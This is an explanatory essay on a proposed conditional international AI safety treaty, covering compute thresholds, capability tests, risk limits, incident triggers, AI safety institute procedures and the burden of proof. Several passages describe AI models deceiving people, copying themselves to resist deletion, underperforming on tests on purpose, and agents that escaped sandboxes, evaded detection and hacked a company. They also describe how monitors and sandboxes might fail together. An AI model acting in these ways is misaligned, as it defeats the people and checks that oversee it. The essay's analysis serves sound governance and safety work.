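# A conditional international AI safety treaty: how a negotiated slowdown would be triggered, verified and enforced

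## What a conditional AI treaty is and where the idea came from

A conditional AI safety treaty is a proposed agreement under which states would let AI development continue until agreed evidence showed that it had become too dangerous, and would then have to halt the dangerous work. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed one in TIME in November 2024, with the United States and China as essential parties. He wanted to prevent loss of control, which would mean that people could no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

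Suppose two states agree to stop training more capable AI models if a public testing body finds a model that can copy itself to outside computers and resist deletion. Both can keep training after they sign, possibly for years. If the testing body reports such a model, both must stop. They do not debate again whether stopping is wise, because they settled that when they signed. The finding that requires them to stop is called the trigger.

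PauseAI, an activist group, wants a treaty with no trigger, which would pause AI development worldwide without waiting for further evidence. This wouldn't depend on anyone recognising the danger in time, but everyone would give up the benefits of further progress from the start, even if the danger turns out to be decades away. A conditional treaty would keep those benefits until it is triggered, at the risk that nobody notices or proves the danger until it is too late to stop.

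Several AI companies have published voluntary pledges with the same if-then form. Each company interprets its own pledge and can rewrite it, and the pledge does not bind its competitors. A treaty would place the duty on states, which would have to impose it on every developer in their territory.

### The basic concepts

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability developers have reached so far. Developers train a model by using a large set of chips to process data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Running the finished model, for users or for research, is called inference. Because training and inference are separate, a state can forbid new training while every existing product stays in service.

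Compute is the computing work that training and inference require, or the capacity to do that work. Training runs are measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to define general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to do that much work, while ten thousand of them running together with no loss of efficiency would take less than 12 days.

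Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals for international rules use a compute threshold to pick out the models that need scrutiny. Capability tends to rise with training compute, and compute is relatively easy to monitor because it requires physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. But a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models as algorithms improve. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, estimated that training algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years, developers could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what had once taken 10²⁵. Compute is also only a rough guide to danger.

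Testers need evaluations to judge a particular model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, distinguishes tests of what a model can do, such as breaking into computer systems, from tests of its propensity to use such abilities for harm. Neither kind of test is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues point out that an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that fails a task in testing may manage it in a slightly different setting.

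Bengio and colleagues describe two ways people might lose control of AI. In the first, a system acquires goals its developers never intended, because the training reward captures only part of what they want or because the system meets situations its training data did not cover. It might then deceive people, exploit security holes or copy itself across servers to keep anyone from intervening. In the second, which requires no deception, companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI and cut back on human checks because they fear that competitors will outpace them. Evaluations of a single model mostly address the first route, so a treaty triggered by such evaluations would protect less well against the second.

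### Why an international agreement

A national law could contain the same if-then clause, but Scholefield and colleagues report three reasons why researchers prefer international rules. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so countries will probably have to cooperate to check who has the means to train large models. The harms also spread beyond the state that permitted them. Finally, states compete, so each is tempted to neglect safety for fear of falling behind.

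Competition between states matters most for a pause. If a government believes the next generation of models may escape control and stops alone, its rival will still build them. The government would give up the economic and military advantages of those models and gain little safety, since an uncontrolled system abroad may threaten its citizens almost as much as one at home. If both states stop, the danger recedes and neither gains on the other. The same government can therefore refuse to pause alone but agree to a mutual pause without contradicting itself.

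This only works for a government that fears uncontrolled AI more than it wants to be ahead. One that would rather win the race than end it has a motive to sign and then cheat. Even a government that prefers a mutual pause will hesitate if it cannot tell whether the other side has stopped. Barten argued in TIME that once the most powerful states had signed, it would be in their interest to verify each other's compliance and to keep uncontrollable AI from appearing elsewhere. That seems right for states that already believe in the danger, but they may lack the means to check.

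A conditional duty is easier to accept for states that do not yet believe AI is dangerous, because they only have to say what they would do if someone showed them that it was. It also moves much of the dispute to how the trigger is defined.

### How the idea developed

The components of the treaty are older than the treaty. "Coordinated Pausing", published by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, proposed that frontier AI developers coordinate pauses based on the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The scheme already used test results as a trigger, but it was designed for rival companies rather than states. A review by Scholefield and colleagues groups it with other proposals in which evaluation results determine whether anyone may develop or deploy a model further.

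Holden Karnofsky, who helped with the early work on if-then commitments in 2023, set out their general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if necessary to get them ready. In his main example, X is the ability to walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model must make sure that determined users cannot get this advice from it and that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal its weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model.

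Karnofsky's political argument for this form is that people can accept it without agreeing on how near the danger is. People who expect the capability soon will expect the commitment to bring important protections soon, while those who think the capability will take decades, or never come, will expect the commitment to require little beyond running evaluations. Most discussion of such commitments in mid-2024 concerned voluntary pledges by companies, but Karnofsky presented them as a general framework that governments could also use and regulators could enforce.

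Bengio and colleagues had proposed a similar idea to governments a few months earlier, in their paper with 25 authors. According to the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024), its publication in the journal Science coincided with the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The paper called for policies that "automatically trigger" when AI reaches certain capability milestones, so that strict requirements take effect if AI advances rapidly and relax if progress slows. It also called for governments to be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems if they showed worrying capabilities, until adequate protections were ready. The paper uses the phrase "if-then commitments" more narrowly, for stopgap commitments it asked major AI companies to make while governments completed their regulations.

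Barten openly built on this work and added the treaty. In his TIME article, he turned the if-then form into an obligation between states. Once AI came too close to loss of control, the signatories would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders. He had little confidence in alignment, the main technical remedy, which aims to make a superhuman AI act according to human values. Research on it was advancing more slowly than AI itself, nobody had settled whose values to use, and one friendly AI would not necessarily stop an unfriendly one. He thought an immediate pause would be hard to sell, because the missing pieces of human-level AI might still take a long time to find. But he also thought a single breakthrough comparable to the transformer, the 2017 innovation behind modern language models, might bring human-level AI within a few months of training. That would be too little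 time to negotiate a treaty, so states would have to agree on one beforehand.

The article is much vaguer about when development should halt. Barten proposed to leave that decision to the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, and admitted that deciding how close is too close would remain difficult. He suggested that a laboratory might go on developing a general-purpose model if it could show a risk of loss of control below, say, 0.002% a year, which he described as the safety threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal of 0.01% a year for damage to a reactor's core, which is five times as high. The lack of a method for estimating the risk matters more than this gap. Bengio and colleagues had called rigorous risk assessment for frontier AI an open challenge, and it is hard to see how a laboratory could have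 demonstrated either figure.

In 2025 Barten revised the proposal with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin, after a review of the competing designs. Their version applies a compute threshold before the evaluations and widens the grounds for a pause from loss of control to any unacceptable risk, including malicious use.

### The view that the danger is too remote

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has long rejected the premise. Barten quoted his remark that the debate about existential risk resembles "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Gizmodo reported that LeCun, then at Meta, had similarly told the Financial Times that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. The comparison makes a serious point, because people who write rules for a machine that does not yet exist may well guess wrong about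 how it will work and fail, and meanwhile their rules burden research on existing machines.

LeCun, now executive chairman of AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026), has not softened since. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that large language models are very limited and no viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). His disagreement with people who warn of extinction therefore starts with the technology. He also told Forlini (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026) that the prospect of AI wiping out humanity did not worry him "at all". When agents at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026, LeCun blamed the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, which he called leaky and horribly designed. He considered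 such incidents "totally preventable".

LeCun is more troubled by regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors, according to De Agostini (2026) in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) adds that he would rather regulate applications of AI than research. LeCun's company works on a rival to language models, so he has a commercial stake in his forecast, but the heads of the companies whose warnings he dismisses also have a commercial stake in theirs.

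Karnofsky's argument answers part of this. If LeCun is right about the technology, the treaty is never triggered and nobody has to stop training. But the argument doesn't resolve his worry about regulatory capture, because a treaty of the 2025 kind requires audits and reporting even before it is triggered, and large companies can afford these more easily than small ones. A halt to training would also restrict research, and he opposes that kind of regulation on principle.

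Bengio draws the opposite lesson from the events of 2026. In his speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September, he said that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks. He also said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet describe themselves as locked in a race to make them more powerful. He and LeCun disagree less about what the agents did than about what to conclude from it. LeCun may well be right that better engineering would have contained these agents, but a leading developer tried to contain its agents and failed, and more capable ones will presumably be harder to contain.

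Some critics now object that the conditional approach waits too long. Meta, LeCun's former employer, has changed its tone, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in 2026 that humanity might lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, reported that US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Barten wrote in 2024 that all existing AI was far below the level at which control might fail. His case for waiting depends on that judgement, which has to be made again for each new generation of models.

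## The terms of the proposed treaty

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommended in March 2025, AI safety institutes (AISIs) would test each large model during training, and the signatory states would have to stop work on any model that the institutes found too dangerous. The terms are a short list at the end of a review of earlier proposals and are much less detailed than a draft treaty.

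Barten explained his proposal in a podcast, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025). His design combines the treaty that pause campaigners want with the scaling policies of AI companies, under which the companies promise to test their own models and hold back dangerous ones. He wanted to keep the tests but not have the companies run them, because people who build AI, he said, focus almost entirely on making it more capable and hold shares in the company. He thought governments should instead weigh a model's safety against its usefulness, a role they have traditionally had.

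### The provisions

A compute threshold would determine which models fall under the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a number. The AISIs would choose one, revise it and decide how to count compute, and they could also add other criteria. Counting is difficult because developers train a model in stages, first on a huge body of text and then with further training that improves particular skills. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include the later stages, or even the compute that a finished model uses when it runs. If a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the first stage and the same amount on later ones, the model crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if the AISIs count both.

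The treaty sets no timetable for revising the threshold. Some proposals in the review call for yearly revisions, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers it cites, want them as often as every couple of months. If efficiency improved at the yearly rate Bengio and colleagues estimated, a threshold left unrevised for a year would be 2.5 times too high. Revising it every two months would keep the error to about 17% at most.

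Developers above the threshold would have to submit their models to audits made up of evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. An AISI or another public body would carry out some of the evaluations, with more access than ordinary users, who can only send the model requests and read its answers. A tester with full ("white-box") access can inspect the model's weights, follow its internal calculations and retrain it to see what it might do in other hands. The review cites an argument by Merlin Stein and colleagues that public bodies with security clearances should run such tests for critical risks. The tests would take place during development, at intervals that the AISIs approve, because a single test of the finished model would come too late if it became dangerous halfway through training.

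The pause provision leaves the burden of proof unclear. The developer apparently has to convince the AISIs that a model poses no unacceptable risk. But states have to pause development only if the AISIs determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the testers. Since evaluations cannot reliably rule out a dangerous capability, testers will often be unable to show that a model is dangerous but also unconvinced that it is safe. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) puts the burden squarely on developers, as it says other high-risk industries do. The AISIs could move towards this position by demanding a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The treaty would allow them to demand one but would not require it.

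The same developers would also face audits of their security and governance. Security audits check how well a company protects its computers and buildings, because a thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safety filters. Governance audits check whether the company has adequate procedures for managing risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. International Atomic Energy Agency teams do similar work at nuclear facilities, where they read documents and interview employees. Accredited private firms could do the audits, since this work is less likely to require sensitive information and other industries have established methods for it. Scholefield and colleagues attach no consequence to failing either audit. An AISI might count poor security against a model, but only its finding about the model can start a pause.

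Governments would rely partly on cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity, to learn who is training what. Providers would have to verify their customers' identities and report, as best they can, how much compute each customer uses. Governments would also oversee the chip supply chain through sales records, remote monitoring of data centres, inspections and, if further research succeeds, components in the chips themselves. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report on it, so the treaty would depend heavily on chip oversight for such companies.

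Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty should ideally cover private and public developers and both civilian and military work. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and the EU's AI Act does so for systems marketed exclusively for those purposes. A treaty that followed this precedent would be easy to evade, because a government could continue a paused project by moving it into its defence ministry.

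The United States and China remain the two essential parties. When the review appeared, China had no official national AISI. Researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work, so Beijing would first have to decide which of them could judge a model on its behalf.

The treaty does not cover some dangers. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, which announced the paper, Barten listed mass unemployment, lasting extreme inequality and the gradual disempowerment of people among the risks he had left for later work.

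### From registration to a pause order

Suppose the AISIs have set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A company in state A, which has signed the treaty, plans to train a model, M, with three times that much.

The company rents its chips from a cloud provider, which first establishes the company's identity and plans. The treaty does not separately require developers to register a model, so M enters the system when the provider reports the company's compute use to state A's designated authority. If the provider reports only compute already used, the authority may not notice M until M has crossed the threshold. State A would be wise to require advance notice, which the treaty does not prohibit.

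State A does require notice, so the audits begin early. An accredited private auditor inspects the company's security and interviews its staff. Meanwhile, state A's AISI approves a schedule with one test after every 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. M passes the first three tests. At the fourth, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP into the run, the testers retrain M slightly and find that it can copy itself to an outside server and evade attempts to delete it. They ask the company for a safety case, and it argues that M has no connection to the internet and that filters block such behaviour. The testers bypass the filters in an afternoon and reject the argument.

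State A's institute may not be able to settle the matter alone, because the treaty gives the decision to the AISIs collectively. State B's institute wants to repeat the test, but state A will not let foreign officials near the weights of its most advanced model. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would probably need to recognise one another's results. B's institute accepts the report without much trouble because A's testers found against a company from their own country. It would have had more reason to doubt them if they had cleared M.

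The institutes agree that M poses an unacceptable risk. State A must order the company to stop training it, under whatever domestic law it has passed for this purpose, and can tell the cloud provider to withdraw the chips. State B uses the treaty's monitoring and inspections to check that training has ended. A company in state B can meanwhile keep training a similar model, because the finding applies only to M and the institutes won't assess the other model until its own next test. The trigger in Barten's 2024 version was broader and would have halted all potentially unsafe training.

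### Where other proposals draw the line

Most of the proposals in the review set a specific compute threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), a draft that the review credits to Miotti and Akash Wasil, would regulate models above 10²¹ FLOP and ban them above 10²⁴. The limits in Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation start at 10²³. Robert Trager and colleagues, whose plan covers civilian AI, suggest 10²⁴ and would require developers to obtain a licence. PauseAI (2024) would forbid general models above 10²⁵ unless their safety could be guaranteed. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their limits by level of risk instead of compute.

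The table shows the threshold at which each proposal would begin to apply. The third column gives the number of chips that would reach that threshold in about twelve days if each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second with no loss of efficiency.

| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Chips to reach it in 12 days | Reserved for an international laboratory | Ban for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | AISIs to decide | – | Nothing | None, only pauses of individual models |
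| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1 | Above 10²⁴, in *Taking control* | Above 10²⁴, in the draft treaty |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 100 | Above 10²³ | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | Nothing | None |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | Nothing | Above 10²⁵, until safety is guaranteed |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | No figure | – | Above "tolerable" risk | Above "unacceptable" risk, until adequate safeguards exist |

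The lowest threshold is one ten-thousandth of the highest. With a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, a university group with a single chip of this kind would come under the rules in less than two weeks, whereas with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, probably only organisations with access to thousands of chips would.

A proposal with a lower threshold can still be less strict, because the consequences of crossing the threshold differ. Under Miotti's draft, a developer just above 10²¹ FLOP would have to follow safety rules, while under PauseAI's plan a developer just above 10²⁵ would have to stop. PauseAI's plan would also apply to any model that has more than 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, or that its developer expects to be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. According to the review, the rules and the laboratory's monopoly in Bilge's treaty both begin at 10²³ FLOP,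 so private developers could not build any model above that threshold.

Miotti's ban is the most drastic for existing products. His draft would prohibit developing, possessing or using models above 10²⁴ FLOP, which he put at around the size of ChatGPT, so governments would have had to withdraw models that people were already using. It would also ban human-level AI outright, however little compute it took. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that monitoring should start at 10²² FLOP. In the conditional treaty, crossing the threshold never stops a model by itself. This makes the choice of threshold less contentious, but it leaves the decision to stop a model entirely to the testers.

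### The case for an international laboratory

Three of the reviewed proposals would let an international laboratory build AI systems that nobody else may build. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe one such laboratory in detail in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. MAGIC would be a single, highly secure facility with the sole right to train models above a compute limit, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. Its member states would have cloud providers block such training everywhere else. Researchers at MAGIC would begin with systems about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. They would slowly move on to more capable systems if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL) would also develop large models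 and do research on alignment.

The main argument for such a laboratory is that it would have no competitors. Safer designs may be less capable or take longer to develop, so a company that builds them risks losing customers to one that does not. A monopoly could work more slowly without that risk. It would also allow research on advanced models to continue under constant supervision, with staff ready to abort a training run, whereas a complete ban would leave researchers without the systems they want to learn to control. Hausenloy and colleagues add that countries with no leading AI company would have an incentive to join, because they would gain some influence over the technology and a share in its benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines.

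They acknowledge that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central institution. Another drawback is that a method that achieved the same capability with a smaller model could leak, and other developers could apply it to larger models. Broad membership also conflicts with tight security, so they suggest that many countries take part in the ban but few in the most sensitive research. They do not address whether states would agree to any of this.

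Scholefield and colleagues cite these proposals but say that they propose no exemption for an international research institute. They give no reason, though Barten's doubts about alignment may explain why. If nobody knows how to control a model, it may escape from an international laboratory as well as from a private one. International ownership would reduce the pressure to race, and strict security would make theft harder, but neither would solve the technical problem of control.

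An exemption would also be less useful in a conditional treaty. MAGIC needs one because its member states would ban all other training above the limit. Under the conditional treaty, an international laboratory could train large models like anyone else if it accepted the same audits. Before a pause, an exemption would only free the laboratory from those audits, which is hard to justify.

The case for a laboratory is stronger after a pause, because someone may have to experiment on M, or on something like it, to find out how to make it safe. A supervised, shared facility would be a better place for this than the company that built M, whose competitors would suspect it of using the time to get ahead. But the scientists from each member state would still take home what they learned. Miotti reserved the largest models for MAGIC in *Taking control*, but the ban in his draft treaty, published about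 a month later, contains no exception for it.

### What the treaty leaves unspecified

A reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a repost of the TIME article by Barten's group, complained that it left crucial details to the institutes. The group conceded that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause. The 2025 version adds procedures but still lacks several rules needed to decide M's case.

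The proposed treaty has no voting rule for the AISIs. If any one institute could order a pause, a state could use its own institute to halt a rival's best model. Requiring unanimity would let the state where the company is based protect it with a single vote. A qualified majority would avoid both problems but raise the question of who votes. The review lists institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. If China joined them with one vote and a decision took two thirds of the eight, the others could pause a Chinese model without China's consent. To pause an American model against American opposition, China would need the votes of five of the remaining six. China would be unlikely to accept that. *Article IV*, the clause on AI training in a rival treaty, does include a voting rule, which would allow exceptions to its limits by a two-thirds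 vote of an executive council.

The treaty also does not provide for appeals. A company that thought the testers had made a mistake would presumably turn to its national courts. A judge might then suspend the order for months while other governments accused the state of breaking the treaty. Miotti's draft does have a clause on disputes, but it covers only disputes between states, which are to negotiate or find some other peaceful means.

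Without deadlines, the treaty could fail even if everyone acted in good faith. At the time of the fourth test, M still had 10²⁶ FLOP of training left, which would take less than twelve days on 100,000 chips of the kind in the table. If the AISIs spent a month comparing results and state A took another month to draft its order, the company would have finished the model before anyone told it to stop. The AISIs could require developers to suspend training during each test, since they approve the schedule, but this is not in the provisions.

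Finally, the treaty does not specify how a pause ends. The company might retrain M and ask for another test, but no provision obliges an AISI to run one or establishes whether a favourable result would lift the order. Under *Article IV*, some halted training runs could resume only with the approval of an international agency. Miotti's draft would let its agency lift the ban on the largest models if the agency had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Without such a rule, a company could not tell what it had to prove to resume work, and a state that wanted to keep a foreign competitor's model on hold could keep asking for more evidence.

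## What evidence would start a pause, and who would decide

Negotiators could tie a pause to the compute a developer uses, a model's capabilities in tests, an estimate of its risk, or an accident. Any of these triggers would let some dangerous models through and stop some harmless ones. The 2025 treaty uses compute to select models for testing but leaves the AISIs to decide what makes a risk unacceptable.

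### Training compute

A compute trigger is based on the number of operations used to train a model. Regulators can apply it before the model exists, because a developer has to assemble the chips for a large run in advance. The model also can't change the count by behaving well in a test.

Compute is only loosely related to danger. Scholefield and colleagues note that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. A developer with better methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold, or make a finished model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools. A huge weather-forecasting model might cross the threshold without threatening anyone. Counting parameters too would add little, since they tend to rise with compute, and researchers have no standard way to measure the quality of training data. Compute is therefore useful for choosing which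 models to test, but crossing a compute threshold is a poor reason to stop a model.

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. They would set the thresholds using a more direct measure of general ability, perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one eighth would score 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

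Calculating perplexity takes little compute, and regular scores would let states see when a model was nearing a threshold. However, two developers' scores are comparable only if both test on the same text and neither trained its model on it. The score may also reveal little about skills that a model acquires in later training, such as hacking. Altman and Brockman did not propose a threshold value or say who would apply one.

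### Dangerous-capability tests

A capability trigger depends on whether a model can do specific harmful things, such as break into well-protected computers or help a novice make a weapon. This is much closer to what a treaty is meant to prevent, but the test results are hard to interpret.

Luca Righetti explained in 2024 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a model's high score on a knowledge test doesn't show it could teach a layperson to build a biological weapon, because laboratory work takes more than knowledge. The UK's AI Safety Institute had commissioned questions that nobody could answer with a simple web search, and the best models did about as well as doctoral students who had an hour for each question. FutureHouse, a start-up, then tested whether models could find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure, and they did much worse than researchers with doctorates. Even if a later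 model passed that test, a layperson might not know what to ask it or how to handle the equipment.

Righetti concluded that a model that fails such a test is probably safe, but that passing doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous. When a model passes, companies write a harder test. He worried that models might soon match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify a pause.

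In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. Reaching it would have required the company to make a written case about the dangers. Anthropic added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

A simple calculation shows how much the difficulty of a test affects what testers should conclude from the result. Suppose they initially think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. How they should revise that estimate after the test depends on the pass rates, and the ones below are invented.

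| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy knowledge test | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Realistic trial | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| Easy test, with models that hide their ability | 50% | 60% | 17% | 24% |

A pass on the easy test barely changes the estimate, because most harmless models pass too. A pass on the realistic trial is alarming, but a fail is less reassuring than a fail on the easy test. A treaty would therefore need easy tests to clear models and hard ones to justify a pause. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately underperform, in which case a fail is no longer reassuring, as in the last row.

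Testers can also miss a danger through poor technique, because small changes in how they phrase a task can change the score. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the effect was probably small. Righetti's point that a low score is reassuring holds only if the testers have tried hard to make the model succeed.

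Righetti proposed starting with a test that would convince almost anyone and working backwards to something practical. In his hypothetical trial, non-experts would each get $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. A clear difference between the groups would be strong evidence, though Righetti admitted that people might still disagree about whether a success rate of 5% was enough or 50% was needed. The trial would also be slow, and M, the model in the earlier example, would finish training long before it ended. A state that waited for such a trial would have to suspend training before it had the evidence.

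### Estimated risk

Barten suggested in TIME that the risk of losing control should be kept below 0.002% a year. This limit would in principle avoid the problem of interpreting test scores, and it sets a single standard for every model, whatever the source of the danger. But it amounts to one loss of control in 50,000 years of operation, a rate too low for anyone to confirm by watching systems run.

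If the true risk of failure is p a year and each year is independent, the chance of seeing no failure in N years is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives pN ≈ 3, so after N years without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below about 3/N. Lowering that bound to 0.002% would take 150,000 system-years without a failure, which could be one system running for 150,000 years or 150,000 independent systems running for one year.

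Running many copies of one model doesn't solve this, because the copies share flaws and might all fail in the same situation. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a long record would mostly describe systems no longer in use. And people might not be able to recover from the first failure.

Scholefield and colleagues cite a US goal of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. Showing from operating records alone that reactors meet this goal would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 75 years for a fleet of 400 reactors. Nuclear engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies and from the ways those failures combine. Core damage is less serious than a large release of radiation, since the building around the reactor may contain the radiation. Negotiators who borrowed a nuclear limit would have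 to decide whether loss of control is more like core damage or a large release.

A safety case for an AI system would need the same kind of calculation. The developer would list the ways people could lose control of the system, estimate how often each might begin, and show how likely each safeguard is to fail. Suppose the model attempts to escape in one year out of ten, monitors miss one attempt in a hundred, and the sandbox fails to stop one in fifty of those. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.002% a year, which is exactly the limit. But a model clever enough to evade the monitors may also be good at breaking sandboxes. If the sandbox fails half the time once the monitors have missed an attempt, the risk is 0.05% a year, or 25 times the limit.

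The developer needs evidence about how the safeguards fail together, and nobody has enough of it. Scholefield and colleagues say that safety cases may rest in the short term on evaluations showing that a model lacks a certain capability, and only later on mathematical models or formal proofs. The UK institute has published a provisional outline of such a case for cyberattacks. A developer can't make this kind of argument once the model has the capability, which is when a treaty would need it most.

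A risk estimate can be too low because the people who made it overlooked a way the harm could happen. It can also be so high that it stops a safe model, if they guess pessimistically at every step. Barten's wording applies the 0.002% limit to each model separately, so fifty models that each just met it would together pose a risk of about 0.1% a year. Until researchers have tested failure rates for each safeguard, the limit is better as a statement of how safe people want AI to be than as a trigger for a pause.

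### A serious incident

An incident trigger would start a pause in response to something a system has done, such as copying itself to an outside server or attacking a company. This evidence depends little on theory and may be the easiest to act on politically. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to be required to report harmful incidents.

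A pause triggered by incidents may come too late, because the first serious incident may be irreversible. A company may also fail to notice an incident or choose to conceal it. Other incidents would cause false alarms because they look worse than they are. If a careless engineer leaves a test environment connected to the internet and a model gets out, the right response may be to fix the environment rather than halt a whole class of models. A treaty would therefore have to define severity in advance. It would also have to count near misses, since waiting for deaths would lose most of the warning.

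OpenAI has a small version of this trigger. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company extended its automatic monitoring, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. Frequent false alarms are tolerable because each one interrupts only a single activity for a short time. States could copy this by halting the affected run at once and deciding about similar models after an investigation.

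### Who has to prove what

Righetti assumed that governments would have to prove a model dangerous before they could stop it. In a note, he cites a political reason for this from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A pause would be expensive, and some people would lose much more than others, so those who impose it owe everyone an explanation.

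Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" instead. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the same position because a model with harmful goals may have reasons to hide them, which makes the absence of visible danger weak evidence of safety, and because developers will have more money and power than the auditors who check their work. The post concedes that progress may be gradual and failures easy to notice, but argues that relying on this would be extremely risky.

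The disagreement is largely about how bad it would be to let a dangerous model continue, compared with pausing a harmless one, and no test result will settle that. If the first mistake were 99 times as bad as the second, a state that wanted to minimize expected harm should pause whenever the chance of danger exceeded 1%. In the table above, even a model that had failed the easy test would be over that limit, at 3%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the state should wait until the chance of danger passed 50%. Someone who shares LeCun's view of extinction will choose a ratio closer to the second case.

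If regulators had to prove danger conclusively, the pause might never come. Strictly requiring developers to prove safety would amount to an immediate pause, because developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, as Miotti and Wasil acknowledge. Neither standard suits a conditional treaty. Miotti and Wasil suggest using broader risk assessments in practice.

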